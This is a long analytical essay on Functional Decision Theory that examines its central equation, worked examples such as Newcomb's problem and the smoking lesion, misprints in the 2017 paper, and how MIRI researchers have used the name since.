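- Setting F-lesion to "refrain": *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

The $10,000 comes from the 1% chance of avoiding cancer with the lesion, and the $990,000 from the 99% chance without it. Neither amount depends on the agent's output, so smoking is better by *p* × $1,000. If *p* is one half and *q* is zero, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining $500,000, so FDT recommends smoking. An agent without the lesion would lose by smoking and so refrains, which is why the correct value of *q* is zero.

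Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the smoking lesion problem is contrived, since the agent must choose without knowing its own desires, and they advise philosophers to abandon it. But the problem does show how much the verdict depends on the graph. Suppose someone reused the Newcomb graph and drew arrows from a single node F to both smoking and cancer. Refraining would then be worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so equation (4) would recommend refraining. The act and its outcomes have the same correlations under both graphs, but the verdict changes because the graph determines which of those correlations the agent preserves when it imagines a different choice.

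To decide whether to draw an arrow from an agent's output to a prediction, one has to know how the predictor makes her predictions as well as how often she is right. Levinstein and Soares give an example in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this would draw no arrow and would take both boxes, because its choice doesn't affect its eye colour.

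Equation (4) is therefore definite in the same way as Pearl-style CDT. It gives a verdict only once someone has drawn the graph *G*, and critics of FDT dispute some of these graphs.

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out a limit to the comparison with CDT. An experiment that randomly assigns acts to similar agents could in principle reveal what CDT needs to know, but nobody can yet describe an experiment that would reveal what depends on a function's output.

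### When both boxes are transparent

The difference in how CDT and FDT treat observations matters in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. It has no effect in the original, where the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing. In the variant, the predictor puts the million in box B only if she predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full. The agent sees the million. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000.

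FDT's graph now has two nodes for the agent's output, F-full for when it sees a full box and F-empty for when it sees an empty one. The prediction depends on F-full. It determines what is in the box, and so which of the two nodes sets the agent's act. Since the agent sees a full box, it intervenes on F-full. Suppose that it would take both boxes if it saw that B was empty. The possible results are:

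| | Prediction right (99%) | Prediction wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-full is "one-box" | B is full, agent gets $1,000,000 | B is empty, agent gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
| F-full is "two-box" | B is empty, agent gets $1,000 | B is full, agent gets $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

FDT therefore recommends taking only box B. The agent can see that the box is full, but it still counts the cases where it would have been empty. (In another misprint, the paper gives "$110,00" for the bottom row's full-box case, which contributes $10,010 to the average.)

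Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by comparing the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and takes it to town only if she predicts it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. They argue that the two problems have the same structure, and that many people who would take both boxes think the hitchhiker should pay.

Kocurek, who favours CDT, agrees in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT recommends one-boxing here, though he counts this among its "highly counterintuitive" verdicts. He restates FDT with counterfactuals in place of a graph and also finds that it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem. So people on both sides of the debate can work out what FDT recommends in the standard cases.

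### A misprint that would reverse the verdict

The paper's expression for the transparent problem doesn't match equation (4). Just before the calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agent maximises the expected value of V given do(F-full = *a*, Obs = full), in the notation used here. The original expression is missing a closing bracket.

Read literally, the extra term would make the agent condition on seeing a full box. The agent would then ignore both cells of the table where the box is empty and compare $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,001,000 for two-boxing, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes.

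The term is almost certainly a slip, because the calculation that follows includes the empty-box cases and the text says that an FDT agent does not condition on its observations. The term may be left over from the CDT expressions shortly before, where it is correct.

The version with the extra term is still a possible theory. MacDermott and colleagues define FDT as equation (4) does, without conditioning on observations, and call a variant that does condition on them "updateful FDT". They also describe an "updateless CDT", which chooses a whole decision rule by its physical effects and also doesn't condition on observations.

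They compare the theories in the two Newcomb problems and in the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents with identical source code each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each agent does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
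| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

FDT one-boxes with transparent boxes because it doesn't update, and updateless CDT also one-boxes, without any logical nodes. The logical nodes matter in the twin dilemma, where the twin's choice is not a physical effect of the agent's.

The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* explains why this question doesn't come up for CDT. An agent can't have observed the effects of an act it hasn't yet performed. In a dependency graph, however, the agent may have observed something downstream of its output, such as the million in box B. Anyone who applies the "do" operation to such a graph has to decide whether the agent keeps that observation or sets it aside.

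Equation (4) settles the matter by never conditioning on observations. The informal description of FDT, that one should choose the best output for one's decision function, is consistent with both of the last two theories in the table.

The equation is also precise enough to expose a mistake in another of the paper's examples. A blackmailer threatens to run a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays her $1,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent would pay. If the agent's output when threatened is "pay", it always receives the threat and loses $1,000. If its output is "refuse", it receives the threat only when the blackmailer mispredicts, so its average loss is her error rate times $1,000,000.

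FDT therefore recommends refusing if her error rate is below 0.1% and paying if it is higher. Yudkowsky and Soares correctly say that the agent refuses at 0.09%, where refusing costs $900 on average. They also say that it pays at 0.011%, but refusing would cost only $110 at that rate. They presumably meant 0.11%, where refusing would cost $1,100.

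## What the authors left undecided, 2017 to 2020

Equation (4) yields a recommendation once someone supplies a dependency graph. The 2017 paper includes several qualifications about where the graph comes from and whether the equation is the right one. Some could change what FDT recommends, while others affect only the case for adopting it.

### Reasoning about impossible outputs

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". They think the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. They note, as Yudkowsky had for TDT, that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures being false. An FDT agent also needs only a small part of the general theory, mainly how other people's predictions would change if its function had a different output, and humans already handle that kind of question fairly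 well.

The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. A mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false doesn't know whether it is, but an FDT agent facing Newcomb's problem must suppose that its function outputs two-boxing even though it is almost certain that it will one-box. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both authors worked, drew a similar distinction in March 2017 in *New paper*, its announcement of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Logical induction is a method for giving mathematical conjectures reasonable probabilities, but it doesn't explain how to calculate expected utilities for inconsistent scenarios, so MIRI treats these as distinct problems.

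Yudkowsky and Soares require an agent who imagines a different choice to change "all and only" the things that subjunctively depend on her function's output, but they "bracket the question of exactly how she achieves this feat of imagination".

If there is a fact about what depends on the output, this omission can't change FDT's verdict. The verdict follows from the true dependencies, and some methods of finding them are more accurate than others. If there is no such fact, choosing a method amounts to choosing a verdict. The 2017 paper supports both readings. It calls for a graph that "accurately describes" the effects of changing a logical variable, which implies that there is a fact to describe. But it also compares the imagined scenarios to notes on scratch paper, and it takes no position on whether computations exist as objects in their own right.

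### Imagining a different function

In the variant Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT′, the agent considers what would happen if it used a different decision function. It searches a set of other functions for the one that would earn it the most, and acts as that function would. Yudkowsky and Soares reject FDT′ because the agent must still imagine the predictor in Newcomb's problem treating its actual function as if it behaved like the substitute. If the predictor's prediction stayed the same, two-boxing would come out $1,000 ahead, as in CDT.

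This argument assumes that the predictor would have studied the same function whichever one the agent used. Kocurek suggests reading "the agent's decision algorithm" as referring, in each possible world, to the algorithm the agent uses there. If the agent had used another function, the predictor would have studied that one, so nothing impossible has to happen. He argues that FDT then keeps its usual verdicts in Newcomb's problem and the lesion problem. This reading no longer helps if an agent is certain which function it runs and would remain certain whatever output it imagined. Kocurek thinks few humans are in that position, but an artificial agent with access to its source code might be.

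The twin prisoner's dilemma is a harder test for this approach, because the twin isn't studying the agent. If the agent had run a different program, its twin might well have kept the original one, and the agent would do better by defecting, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent cooperates. Asking about a different function can therefore give a different verdict from theirs, even when the question involves nothing impossible.

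### The formula that equation (4) replaced

Just before equation (4), Yudkowsky and Soares write down a more ambitious formula, which they call FDT*:

FDT*(*P*, *x*) = argmax over *a* in A of E(V | true(F = *a*))

F is now the output of FDT given only *P* and *x*, since the formula has no graph. The "true" operator takes a logical sentence and changes *P* to represent a scenario where that sentence is true. The changed *P* would give, for example, the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false.

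If the "true" operator were defined, FDT would be as definite as EDT, and any two agents with the same probabilities, utilities and observations would calculate the same expected utilities. The authors didn't know how to define it, so they supplied the missing information as a graph and reused Pearl's "do" operation.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that equation (4) rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's equation. Pearl had explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They also doubt whether anyone can satisfactorily construct the graphs the equation needs within Pearl's framework. If that is impossible for some problems, equation (4) has no correct input for them.

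Footnote 9 mentions another way to fill the gap. Some functional decision theorists hope to condition on "F = *a*" as EDT conditions on an act, which would give "an evidential version of FDT". This needs conditional probabilities that work even for false logical sentences, and the authors say no formal definition of these exists.

The evidential version could give a different result from equation (4). Conditioning preserves every correlation in *P* between the function's output and the rest of the world, while the "do" operation preserves only those that the graph represents as dependence. If an agent's probabilities linked its output to termites in its house, but the graph had no arrow between them, only the evidential version would treat the choice as relevant to the termites.

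### Functional decision theorists who reject the equation

In footnote 8, Yudkowsky and Soares say that some functional decision theorists don't fully endorse the paper's equations, and that graphs are not the only way to formalize FDT. They add that their arguments rely on graphs only to show which variables are independent of which others. With or without a graph, any version of CDT that makes the prediction independent of the act will two-box, and any version of FDT in which the prediction matches the function's output 99% of the time will one-box. The standard verdicts therefore depend less on the choice of formalism, but they still require agreement about which variables are independent.

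The footnote also affects what "FDT" means. If someone can reject equation (4) and still be a functional decision theorist, the name must cover more than that equation.

"Functional Decision Theory" (2017) presents a version of the theory that chooses an action, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a policy. According to footnotes 7 and 16, they use the simpler version for ease of exposition. As far as they can tell, the choice between versions matters only in certain problems with several agents, none of which appear in the paper.

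It could matter, for example, when two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms and one sees the number 1 while the other sees the number 2. Each presses button A or button B, and both receive $10 if they press different buttons. Under equation (4), the copy that sees 1 intervenes only on its function's output for 1. If it thinks A and B are equally likely outputs for 2, each button has an expected payoff of $5, so the buttons are tied. If both copies break the tie by pressing A, they get nothing.

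An agent that compares policies can find the policy "press A on seeing 1 and B on seeing 2", which is worth $10. The reverse policy is also worth $10, but copies that break ties the same way will choose the same policy.

### What counts as a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that it earns more utility than its rivals. They limit this claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem, because no theory can do best in every problem. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to agents who follow EDT.

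Footnote 15 describes a problem case for this definition, a game that punishes anyone who does the same thing as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, while a CDT or EDT agent might win. Suppose the copy presses button A. Anyone who presses B then wins, whatever theory they follow, so the game seems to satisfy the informal definition of fairness, but the authors consider it unfair. They would rather compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent playing against its own copy, but they don't know how to match up games this way in general.

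Fairness does not appear in Equation (4), so a better definition of it would not change FDT's verdicts, but it could change the evidence for FDT. The authors say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. Without a formal definition, a critic who finds such a problem may simply disagree with them about whether it is fair. They also acknowledge that they don't yet know what it would formally mean for a decision theory to be optimal.

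### "One simple and coherent decision rule"

Yudkowsky and Soares make some confident claims alongside these hedges. They say FDT has "one simple and coherent decision rule" that needs no ad hoc adjustments for new problems, and they conclude that it yields "a concrete step-by-step procedure".

The claim about a procedure is consistent with the hedges because it applies only to an agent that already has a probabilistic model of the world and "a theory of subjunctive dependencies". Such an agent can use Equation (4) to decide what to do. A page later, the authors say the main open question is how to discover these dependencies from observation and experiment.

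The claim that there is one simple rule is harder to defend. Equation (4) is one rule, but the authors prefer another and acknowledge functional decision theorists who don't fully endorse it. The claim that FDT avoids ad hoc adjustments also depends on the graphs, which must be different for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. Without a general method for drawing them, an adjustment that the equation makes unnecessary could reappear in the graph.

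### *Cheating Death in Damascus*

The shorter paper by Levinstein and Soares grew out of material cut from early drafts of the longer one, as MIRI explained in *New paper*, its announcement of the longer paper. Those drafts also covered proof-based decision theory, which is one of Arbital's partial definitions of FDT's missing operator. Levinstein and Soares presented their paper at a workshop in May 2017, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published it in May 2020.

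The workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals on which they are not all trivially true. A full specification also needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, because a predictor may run only "a decent but imperfect approximation" of the agent.

The authors do commit to the principle, also found on Arbital, that all instances of the same function must change together. This is enough to make FDT cooperate with an exact twin, but it doesn't settle Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, because a predictor can be that accurate without running the agent's function.

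A revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, anonymised for the journal's referees, relies less on exact copies. Levinstein and Soares argue that a reliable predictor's prediction will depend on the agent's algorithm, however the prediction is made. Yet they also describe a predictor who looks only at eye colour, whose predictions don't depend on the agent's output. That predictor could still have an excellent record, so reliability must mean more than being right often. If it means that the prediction would have matched any choice the agent made, then calling a predictor reliable already assumes the dependence that the argument is supposed to establish.

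The authors say that the missing theory doesn't affect their examples, because in all of them it is clear what depends on the agent's output. One example is Death on Olympus, in which Death has predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and plans to meet it there. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo or climb Mount Olympus. Dying in either city is worth $0 and escaping Death there is worth $1,000. On Olympus, dying is worth $500, because the agent gets to talk to the gods, and escaping is worth −$1. An FDT agent expects Death to be wherever it goes, so it climbs Olympus and gets $500. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed, and wherever Death is, either city is worth more than Olympus. It therefore goes to a city, where it dies and gets $0.

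In Murder Lesion, a case Joyce discussed, the dependencies are much less clear. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A lesion that affects 20% of people makes them bolder but also makes them miss. Among people with the lesion, 80% shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0.

The lesion can't alter F, the output of the agent's decision function, because that function is fixed, so the graph can't include an arrow from the lesion to F. Levinstein and Soares therefore call the case underspecified for FDT and add a mechanism. In their version, everyone has an inborn tendency either to shoot or to hold back, which overrides FDT's advice with probability *y*. In the remaining cases, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 on average, so FDT recommends shooting.

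This mechanism doesn't fit the original figures. In the authors' model, the tendency to shoot is as common among people with the lesion as the tendency to hold back is among people without it. If everyone follows FDT's advice to shoot unless their tendency overrides it, the two groups' shooting rates add up to 2 − *y*, which is at least 100%, but in the original case they add up to 90%. The authors present their version as one of many and warn that others may have different correct answers.

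They also find Psychopath Button hard to model. The agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. If psychopathy consists of dispositions to act, it depends on F, and FDT recommends not pressing. The authors mention that one could instead model psychopathy like the lesion, as something that influences acts without going through F. Pressing would then not affect whether the agent is a psychopath, so FDT could recommend it to an agent that probably isn't one.

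### Uncertainty about the graph

The revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* says in a footnote that an FDT agent may be unsure which graph is correct. The agent then gives each graph a probability, calculates the expected utility of an act under each one, and takes the weighted average.

This makes the graph less of an obstacle in Newcomb's problem. One-boxing is $979,000 better if the prediction depends on F and $1,000 worse if it doesn't. An agent therefore one-boxes if it gives the first graph a probability above about 0.1%.

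The same method is awkward in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of having the lesion. Smoking is then worth $500 more than refraining under the authors' graph, but $979,000 less under a graph in which cancer depends on F. The agent should refrain if it gives the second graph a probability of 0.06% or more. FDT therefore recommends smoking only if the agent is almost certain that the second graph is wrong, and the authors have no general theory to justify such confidence. Another footnote says that an agent can "partially" read the dependencies off its conditional probabilities, but these two problems can have exactly the same probabilities, so this can't distinguish them.

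### FDT as a generalization of UDT

The workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as "a generalization of" Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) and a successor to timeless decision theory (TDT). The longer 2017 paper makes a weaker connection, listing Dai among several writers who had explored ideas "reminiscent of FDT".

MIRI explained the stronger description in its March 2017 announcement. The name "UDT" had come to cover many ideas, including UDT 1, UDT 1.1 and proof-based approaches. FDT captured much but not all of what they had in common, and MIRI meant it to be "a more general umbrella category" with fewer philosophical commitments.

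Equation (4) doesn't fit the description of FDT as a generalization of UDT. It requires a graph and the "do" operation, whereas Dai left open how an agent should work out the consequences of its outputs, so in that respect the equation is narrower than UDT 1. FDT can generalize UDT only if "FDT" means the broader idea of choosing a function's output, which many different equations could express.

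The workshop version doesn't specify the authors' preferred equation either. A footnote says that their favoured version of FDT differs from CDT in further ways and refers readers to Dai's 2009 post. In that post, the agent chooses an output for the input it has received, while in the longer 2017 paper the preferred approach is to choose a whole policy, which Dai introduced in 2010.

The anonymised revision of *Cheating Death in Damascus* still calls FDT a generalization of earlier work, but replaces the names with "citations redacted". The claim therefore remained in the paper at least until peer review, though the redacted sentence doesn't show whether the published version names UDT. Neither the workshop abstract nor the abstract published in 2020 mentions a predecessor.

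The published abstract leaves out a sentence from both earlier versions about what a full specification of FDT would require. But in a passage of the article that Kocurek quotes, Levinstein and Soares still say that "a more worked out theory" of counterpossibles is necessary for FDT to succeed. They had written in the conclusion of the anonymised revision that FDT would "remain underspecified in important respects" until it either had an account of reasoning about tautologies and contradictions or was reformulated to avoid the problem.

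## How its developers have used the name since 2018

The 2017 paper compares FDT with CDT and EDT, so readers who already knew timeless and updateless decision theory (TDT and UDT) were unsure how FDT related to them. In 2018 a LessWrong user, Chris Leong, started a thread about this, *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, and asked, among other things, for the simplest problem in which FDT and UDT give different results.

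One participant replied that FDT and UDT were "the same thing" and that only the branding had changed. Another considered FDT a "downgrade", because an agent using equation (4) chooses an act for the observation it has received, while a UDT 1.1 agent chooses a whole policy. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares state in footnotes that they also prefer choosing policies. The second participant is right about the published equation, but the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer is roughly the same as UDT.

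### Why MIRI chose a new name

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the thread several reasons for the name "FDT". He repeated MIRI's point that "UDT", with or without modifiers, had come to cover very different things, and he thought "UDT" was less likely to catch on than "FDT". He considered "UDT 1.1" clearer but awkward to say. He had also heard someone describe UDT as FDT plus a theory of anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place in the world. A separate name for the FDT part would let people evaluate it on its own.

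According to Bensinger, "FDT" originally referred to the "superset/family of UDT-ish views". But the paper explained the idea in terms close to CDT because that was easier, and he thought some people had started using "FDT" only for the versions of UDT that most resemble CDT. By 2018 the name therefore had both a broad and a narrow meaning.

Bensinger was not an author of the paper, but he also passed on a message from Soares, a co-author. Soares wrote that Wei Dai, who invented UDT, did not endorse FDT's focus on causal-style graphs. As Soares remembered it, Dai wanted an agent to condition on its output, much as EDT conditions on an act, using probabilities that cover logical facts as well as physical ones. Soares recalled that this was one reason Dai declined to be a co-author. Soares added that he had tried to make the paper's formalization general enough to "technically include" Dai's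 approach.

Dai gave his own reasons in the comments on Issa Rice's *Comparison of decision theories* (2019), another LessWrong post. He finds conditioning simpler and more elegant, and knows of no compelling argument for the graphs. He also regards conditioning as part of UDT's original specification, and he thought that if he had signed a paper with a different focus, people would have wondered what had changed his mind. He acknowledged that his approach has unresolved problems and supported other people exploring "causal-style FDT".

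Equation (4) can accommodate Dai's approach, at least formally. If no arrows lead into F, the "do" operation has none to cut. If arrows also lead from F to everything correlated with it, then setting F to "one-box" gives the same probabilities as learning that F is "one-box". An agent who wants to condition can therefore use equation (4) with a graph that treats everything correlated with F as dependent on F.

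That generality makes the equation less informative. An agent with this graph will take account of termites in its house if they happen to be correlated with its output, and an agent whose graph omits that arrow will not. Both apply equation (4), so the disagreement between Dai and Soares becomes one about which graphs are legitimate.

### Two rooms and two buttons

The choice between acts and policies affects what FDT recommends even when everyone accepts the same graph. The 2018 thread has its own version of the game with two rooms and two buttons. One person wakes up in a red room and another in a blue room, and both get $100 if they press different buttons. Suppose they run the same decision function, which could implement four policies:

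| Button in the red room | Button in the blue room | Each person gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $100 |
| B | A | $100 |
| B | B | $0 |

An agent that compares policies will choose one of the two policies that pay $100, and both people will choose the same policy if their function breaks ties by a fixed rule.

Under equation (4), the person in the red room chooses only the function's output for red and must rely on her expectations about its output for blue. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the output for blue is A, pressing B is worth $90 and pressing A is worth $10, so she presses B. If the person in the blue room has the same expectation about red, he also presses B, and they get nothing. They would have succeeded if both had expected A for red and B for blue, but equation (4) does not guarantee that they start with matching expectations.

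The participant who proposed this example added two variants. In the first, a single person faces the choice on two consecutive days and has forgotten the first day by the second. In the second, a single person wakes up in one of the rooms, and a predictor works out which button they would have pressed in the other room. The person gets $100 if the two buttons differ. These variants challenge the paper's footnotes, which mention a difference between acts and policies only in problems with several agents.

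### A numerical example

The thread contains another single-agent example. An agent is about to learn the value of O, a logical fact that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and will then take action 0 or action 1. A predictor knows the agent's source code but not O. The predictor forecasts *p*, the probability that the agent takes action 1 if O is 0, and *q*, the probability that it takes action 1 if O is 1. The agent's utility depends only on these forecasts:

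U = *p* − 100(*p* − *q*)²

Equation (4) selects a definite action for each observation, so if the forecasts are accurate, *p* and *q* can each only be 0 or 1. There are four possible results:

| Action if O is 0 | Action if O is 1 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −99 |
| 0 | 1 | −100 |

An agent that compares policies always takes action 1 and gets a utility of 1. But suppose an agent that chooses act by act expects to take action 0 in both cases. If it learns that O is 0, changing that one output would lower its utility from 0 to −99. If it learns that O is 1, changing that output would lower its utility to −100. It has no reason to change either output by itself, so its utility stays at 0 even though it could get 1.

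The agent's initial expectations again determine the result. After learning that O is 0, the agent takes action 1 only if it thinks there is more than a 49.5% chance that its output for the other case is 1. If it learns that O is 1, the threshold is 50%.

The problem is less severe if the agent can randomise, as the original formula allows. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.005 while *q* stays at 0 increases utility to 0.0025. Raising *q* to match then increases utility to 0.005, and repeating these steps eventually leads to 1.

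Soares had initially said in the thread that he knew of no case where choosing policies was necessary without coordination between agents. He thought that not updating on observations explained much of what people credited to policy selection. After seeing the numerical example, he agreed that the "multi-agent" restriction was incorrect. He suggested the weaker claim that policy selection matters only in problems that can be transformed into multi-agent ones, where the agents have to coordinate before they observe anything.

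### Guards and inmates

Another LessWrong post, *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, tries to show that equation (4) gives bad advice in a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. The game makes a copy of an agent and randomly assigns one of the two to be a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its own role and then cooperates or defects, with these payoffs:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
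|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

The function can have different outputs for guards and inmates, so the graph has a separate node for each. The post argues that an FDT agent will therefore treat its twin's choice as independent of its own. Guards and inmates each get more by defecting, whatever the twin does. Both defect and get 0 and −1, though they could have had 4 and 3 by cooperating. According to the post, an agent who knew about the game in advance would adopt UDT instead of FDT.

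This argument contains a mistake, because the post assumes that FDT doesn't update on observations but calculates the payoffs as if the agent had updated on its role. An agent that hasn't updated still gives each role a 50% chance, so its output for guards affects both what it does as a guard and what the twin does if the agent is the inmate.

Suppose the output for inmates is "cooperate". If the output for guards is "cooperate", the agent gets 4 as a guard and 3 as an inmate, an average of 3.5. If the output for guards is "defect", it gets 6 as a guard and −5 as an inmate, an average of 0.5. If the output for inmates is instead "defect", the average is 0.5 when the output for guards is "cooperate" and −0.5 when it is "defect". Cooperating as a guard is better in both cases, and the same reasoning favours cooperating as an inmate. Under Equation (4), the agent should therefore cooperate,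 and it can reach this result without comparing policies.

The example supports Soares's point that not updating can produce results that people attribute to policy selection, though it doesn't help with the red and blue rooms, where both people already receive the same payment. It also shows that careful readers of the 2017 paper can easily disagree about what FDT recommends. After a reader, Menotim, mentioned the authors' footnote about policies, a note was added to the post saying that its argument may not apply to the version of FDT the authors prefer.

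### Rice's two versions of FDT

Rice's comparison gives these versions different names, "FDT-action" and "FDT-policy". Rice had read many papers and posts on these theories and was still confused about basic questions, such as how UDT differs from FDT. The comparison sorts theories by whether they choose acts or policies, whether they update on observations, and what kind of "if" they use. Here are the results for some of the theories that Rice classifies as using logical counterfactuals:

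| Theory | What it chooses | Does it update? |
|---|---|---|
| TDT | An act | Yes |
| UDT 1 and FDT-action | An act | No |
| UDT 1.1 and FDT-policy | A policy | No |
| LDT | Unspecified | Unspecified |

Rice also lists problems on which the theories give different answers. In counterfactual mugging, an agent following TDT refuses to pay, while an agent following either version of FDT pays. FDT-action and FDT-policy give different answers to a coordination problem from Dai's 2010 post, which is similar to the two rooms.

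Rice thought that UDT 1 and FDT-action always give the same verdict and asked readers for a counterexample. Dai's comments on the post suggest that the two could disagree in cases like the termite case, if UDT conditions on its output and FDT uses a graph that leaves out some correlations. Rice's table doesn't show this difference because it puts both theories under "logical" counterfactuals.

Even the formula for FDT-policy turned out to be uncertain. Rice originally wrote the function that returns a policy as FDT(*P*, *x*), where *P* is the agent's probabilities and *x* its observation. More than six years later, a reader questioned the notation, and Rice replied that the function probably shouldn't take *x* as an input.

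Whether *x* is an input affects the verdict. If it is, the people in the red and blue rooms compute outputs for different inputs, and the graph can have a separate node for each. When the person in the red room imagines returning another policy, the other person's policy might stay the same, so the two could still press the same button. Without *x*, both people compute the same policy and only then look up what it prescribes for their own room. The Arbital formula already works this way, since the agent uses its sense data only after selecting a policy.

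### FDT as an umbrella term

Abram Demski, also a researcher at MIRI, described FDT more broadly in a 2019 reply to a critique by the philosopher William MacAskill. As he understood it, MIRI intended "FDT" as an umbrella term that would illustrate the most important points without too many commitments, so its vagueness was "partly by design". He called it a "weird umbrella term" because it covers several possible theories but is "kind of specifically supposed to use functional graphs". He had in mind a version of UDT based on what an agent can prove, which seemed to fall under the term but uses no such graphs.

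Demski made a similar point about other names in a comment on Rice's post. He regards CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT as general ideas that one can formalize in several ways, and he calls the broad categories of causal, evidential and logical theories "clusters". He thinks "evidential" means basically one thing, but that there are many accounts of causal counterfactuals and no accepted account of logical ones.

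The researchers discussed the name again in 2021, in a conversation that Bensinger posted as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, asked for a case where FDT and an updateless form of EDT give different verdicts. Demski replied that updateless EDT is a specific theory, whereas FDT is an "overarching framework" for theories in MIRI's style and "may or may not be updateless". He added that FDT with updating is basically TDT.

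Bensinger agreed that FDT was a framework but didn't think it was meant to include TDT. He described the intended meaning as "UDT-ish approaches to decision theory". The disagreement is substantive because UDT pays in counterfactual mugging and TDT refuses. FDT therefore recommends paying in Bensinger's sense, but has no single verdict in Demski's sense, which includes TDT.

Because of the same difference, FDT takes one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and updateful FDT takes both. Demski's usage allows the name to cover both theories, so "FDT one-boxes when the boxes are transparent" would be true only of some forms of FDT.

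Carlsmith had instead been "rounding FDT off" to updateless CDT, a theory that uses causal-style counterfactuals to choose a policy. Bensinger blamed the paper for that impression. He thought FDT had been easier to explain with counterfactuals than with conditional probabilities, but that the paper had failed to make clear that FDT could use either.

Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher in the conversation, put the options into a cube with three dimensions:

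- whether the agent identifies with its algorithm or with a physical object
- whether it reasons in the style of CDT or EDT
- whether it updates on observations

This gives eight combinations. Garrabrant considers the first dimension the heart of FDT and says the paper "may or may not make some choices about the other axes". If the name settles only that dimension, it covers four combinations. Bensinger thought the authors had intended to settle updating as well, which leaves two.

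Demski proposed splitting the first dimension further, by whether an agent thinks of itself as one physical instance, as all the instances of its algorithm, or as the policy that the algorithm implements. The second and third views differ because someone can accept that all copies of an agent choose together but not realise that a predictor may respond to what the agent would do after a different observation. Demski thought this confusion had once been common on LessWrong in discussions of the transparent boxes.

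He also thought it reasonable to doubt that an agent can ignore its observations in general. It is unclear which earlier beliefs a realistic agent should return to, or whether it has a definite set of them. Someone with these doubts might still want an agent to pay in counterfactual mugging and look for another way to get that result. They would treat paying as a requirement for a future theory, so its place in "MIRI-style" decision theory doesn't depend on any existing formula.

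According to Bensinger, the 2017 paper nevertheless calls FDT a theory because it was written for mainstream philosophers, who call CDT a theory even though it has dozens of interpretations. He guessed that people around MIRI might sort ten decision algorithms into about eight theories, while a philosopher might count only two.

This explanation makes the paper's wording compatible with FDT being a family. But the family is still less unified than CDT, whose main versions differ mostly when their background assumptions fail. Versions of FDT can disagree about counterfactual mugging, the transparent boxes and the two rooms even given the same problem description and the same facts about what depends on the agent's output.

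### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Philosophers and critics generally write about FDT as one theory, while people who work with it often speak of versions or flavours.

Kocurek calls FDT "a novel decision theory" and attributes it to both the 2017 paper and *Cheating Death in Damascus*. He treats the lack of an account of counterpossibles as a challenge to this one theory. In 2026 the blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* attacked FDT, describing it as the decision theory "du jour" among the rationalists, the community around LessWrong. When the post appeared on LessWrong, a commenter replied that a significant share of the most accomplished philosophers outside universities accept "some flavor of FDT". An objection to equation (4) might not apply to the version such a philosopher accepts.

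Another proposal, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), would rename the whole subject. It quotes a remark that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". It suggests assuming that LessWrong users were wrong to think they were doing decision theory, and finding another word for what they were doing.

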